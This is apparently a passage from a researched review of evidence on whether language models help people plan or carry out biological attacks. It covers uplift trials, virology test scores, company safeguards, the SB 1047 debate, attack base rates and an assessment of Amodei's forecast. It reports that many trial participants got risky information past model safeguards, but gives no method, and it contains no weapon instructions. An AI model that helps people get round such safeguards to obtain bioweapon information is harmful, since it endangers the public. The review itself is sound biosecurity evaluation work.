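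Refusals are another limitation, particularly for RAND's trial. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. One LLM B team said it had been getting the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the 12. RAND acknowledged that it had not tested models without safeguards, which were the subject of Amodei's forecast. The experts in OpenAI's trial did use a model that answered freely, so their half of the trial is better evidence for judging that forecast, and it also showed the largest gain.

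Neither trial involved any laboratory work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had raised this issue on 2 November 2023 in response to RAND's preliminary report. He wrote that an LLM might save somebody a little time over a search engine, and asked, "But then, do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" (DailyAI (2024) reproduces the post.) OpenAI's researchers found dangerous information online more easily than they had expected, and they also thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. A person with a better plan may still fail in the laboratory. But an LLM could also be more useful for solving laboratory problems than for writing plans, and neither trial would have detected that.

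The models were already old when the debate about them began. RAND's researchers said they had not measured how far the models fell short, so they couldn't tell whether the next generation would close the gap. Christopher Mouton, who led the study, made the same point to the press. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published at the end of 2025, argues for the opposite conclusion about newer models. The two papers are about different models, so they don't contradict each other.

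### From "no measurable change" to "no risk"

RAND worded its result differently in three documents. Its abstract says that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Its press release, as quoted by DailyAI, is titled with the claim that current AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk". Its newsletter of 25 January, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), makes the strongest claim, suggesting that today's LLMs "do not increase the operational risk". Three months earlier, RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) had presented the preliminary study as a warning that AI might help attackers who would once have failed for lack of knowledge.

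"Did not measurably change" is the most defensible of these wordings, although it is still too broad, since the trial measured the quality of plans and not the risk of an attack. "Do not increase" is a stronger claim than a null result can prove. RAND's researchers also read the chat logs and found no output that gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage, which is evidence for the stronger claim, but only for two models with their safeguards on. The full report states that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

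Journalists had similar trouble with OpenAI's result. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. The headline *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) presents the small gain as established. The data don't establish either claim, though either could be true.

People who thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated welcomed both trials. In early February 2024 DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, ran *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* in its newsletter. The unsigned article said that "AI alarmists have managed to create a lot of anxiety" and called the OpenAI study "a welcome antidote". It reported that the differences were not significant, but this did not support its conclusion that GPT-4 was no more likely than web search to help build a bioweapon.

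People worried about AI catastrophe also acknowledged the results. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, posted on LessWrong, a forum with a similar readership, accepted that models did not yet have a strong effect and later added Marcus's objection. Both titles refer only to "current" models. Someone who feared the models of 2025 or 2026 could accept a null result for those of 2023 without changing their mind. That is a fair reply as long as they also say which future result would change their mind.

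### The trials and California's SB 1047

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its chapter *Public Safety* states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. That claim is stronger than either trial could justify, and its footnote cites neither trial. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA cites the RAND study for the more careful statement that it "remains unclear" how much open models add to other sources.

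California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models test whether they could cause catastrophic harm, including mass deaths from biological weapons, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), cites the NTIA report in defence of open models. On 19 August, a second letter by Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons instead, which fits OpenAI's view of where the real obstacles lie. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology industry lobby group NetChoice, calls the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody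 had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, although the bill was about what models might enable people to do.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener 2024). He complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", and said that models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". He relied on press reports, expert opinion and the companies' own statements, including Amodei's testimony. Neither he nor Lofgren mentioned the RAND or OpenAI trials, although these were the most direct evidence then available. Lofgren could have cited the null results, and Wiener could have cited the 0.88-point increase in the experts' scores.

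The trials tested existing models, so they could not have settled whether California should pass SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would initially have covered only models trained with about ten times as much computing power as any that existed. The committee's analysts thought it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill described, but they still supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) also based its support on the dangers of "the next generation of AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

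## Bioweapons: later trials, safeguards and the record of attacks

By the summer of 2025 companies were selling much stronger models than the ones RAND and OpenAI had tested, and researchers began running uplift trials with them. The newer models helped people a great deal with some computer-based tasks and hardly at all with others. The one large laboratory trial produced another null result.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

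Some of the most worrying evidence comes from a test that models take by themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments, some with an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies all the true ones and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same week in September, reports 58%.

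This progress was faster than specialists expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but SecureBio's own testing suggested that a model had matched one by April 2025. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI became that capable.

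A high score on the VCT shows that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, but not that a beginner could ask the right questions or use the answers. Models also do worse on some similar tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to explain in its own words how to fix faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, while a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%.

### Trials at a computer

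In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using LLMs and using only the web. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who could program, to one condition or the other for longer computing tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

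Novices with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of solving a problem correctly compared with novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference is statistically significant, unlike the results of 2024. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so even with LLMs the novices got most of the problems wrong.

Novices using LLMs beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted. That comparison may overstate the novices' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. LLMs alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were ignoring good answers or asking poor questions.

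A much larger trial found no material uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some had only a search engine, and some had a pre-release AI model from the start. Others drafted a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help.

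The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. The standard is strict, so a modest benefit could have missed it. Graders rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans, so good instruction was evidently not enough to produce much better plans.

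The two trials don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues mostly set problems with definite answers, which a model can often supply. An attack plan has many stages, and one bad stage can ruin it. The trials also used different models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a smaller planning trial. Reflection concluded that neither its own Beam nor the rival Kimi K3 gave novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and comparing the two models with each other can't show whether both are more useful than the web.

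In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. Twelve biologists using Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten biologists using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet.

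Even so, nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview contained two critical failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The model on its own averaged 4.0, about the same as the biologists who used it. In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

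### Trials in the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 novices into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The novices received safety training but no teaching in laboratory skills, and had to work out how to do five tasks resembling the steps scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

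The researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

The LLM group looked better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the LLM group reached the step in 21 cases. They pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs may have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances. This estimate deserves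 less weight than the main outcome, because the researchers turned to it only after so few people had finished.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. If ChatGPT made no difference to who succeeded first time, random assignment would still put at least three of those four people in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would have narrowed any gap between the groups.

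### Why success on a screen does not carry over

Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, so each question already contains the details that matter. A novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, LLMs often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices who used them were no better at ordering the right ones than those with only the web. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, one version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

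Some laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

In a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They pointed to people without formal training who had carried out difficult technical projects, and argued that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Hong and colleagues' results partly support them, since over half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on teaching. But about 94% of participants failed to finish the central tasks. Even if a model's instructions are accurate, most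 beginners apparently can't use them to produce a virus within eight weeks.

Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the lab, though they had underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer virologists' questions on the VCT. Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet-only group to finish.

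All of these laboratory results concern beginners. By May 2026, no published wet-lab trial had measured how much AI helps experts, who already have the manual skills and are more likely to spot a wrong answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions. If so, the trials have tested the people AI helps least in a laboratory.

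### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One reason was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that the uplift from Claude was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company applied the protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold.

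In June 2025 OpenAI's executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's "high" category of biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The category covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI first applied it the following month, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

Anthropic's protections for such models include filters that check conversations as they happen, payments to people who find ways around them, and security against model theft. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can now use the company's strongest model, while the public gets a version that blocks or limits some work in biology.

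Amodei's forecast assumed there would be no adequate safeguards, so what ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT do with these measures in place can't show whether it was right. The best tests are the trials that Hong and colleagues and Anthropic ran with the safeguards off.

It is also debatable whether the safeguards were adequate. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards, although the models dated from around mid-2025 or earlier. Anthropic describes the remaining risk of catastrophe from Mythos 5.1 as low but "not negligible". The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that safeguards on leading models, together with compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would reduce the 1.5% yearly risk to 0.4%.

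### The record of attacks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help. Smaller plots involving AI are harder to rule out because police don't always publish a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Even a conversation about poisons may contain nothing that the suspect couldn't have found with a search engine.

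Biological attacks were already very rare. RAND's 2024 report on its trial lists 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which is about 0.017% (the report misprints the percentage) and fewer than one a year. If biological attacks happened at random at that rate, about half of all years would have none.

Large attacks are rarer still, so a few years without one are very weak evidence about whether AI has made them more likely. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic is still 0.3% or that AI has raised it to 1.5%, the two figures from the expert survey. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% in the first case and 98.5% in the second. After one such year, the person should lower their belief in the higher risk from 50% to 49.7%, and after three, to about 49%. A single epidemic should raise it from 50% to 83%.

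The lack of attacks is almost no evidence that the warnings were foolish or that the safeguards worked, because a period without attacks was by far the most likely outcome with or without the safeguards.

### Scoring Amodei's forecast

Amodei's window for AI to become able to supply all the missing expertise ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

Amodei was partly right about ability. In June 2026, within the window, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The summary of its September system card says Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The detailed section of the same card is more tentative, calling it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its "high" category as a precaution and said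 further wet-lab studies might change its assessment. Amodei runs one of the two companies making these judgments, so they are not independent confirmation that he was right.

The results also fall short of what Amodei described, because meaningful help is less than all the missing knowledge. Biologists who used Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 still wrote procedures with about four fatal flaws each. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. Amodei was roughly right about when AI would become useful enough in this field for its makers to need serious protections, but on the published evidence he was too early in predicting when it could replace an expert.

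That verdict could change. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, about a month into the window, and no one has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models released later in the window. Reflection has begun wet-lab trials of more capable models.

His written forecast can't be scored on harm because it covered only ability. His condition was also at best partly met, since two of the leading companies adopted safeguards before or soon after the window opened. The shorter version he gave the senators aloud is easier to interpret as a prediction of attacks. Anyone who interpreted it that way and expected an attack by July 2026 was wrong.
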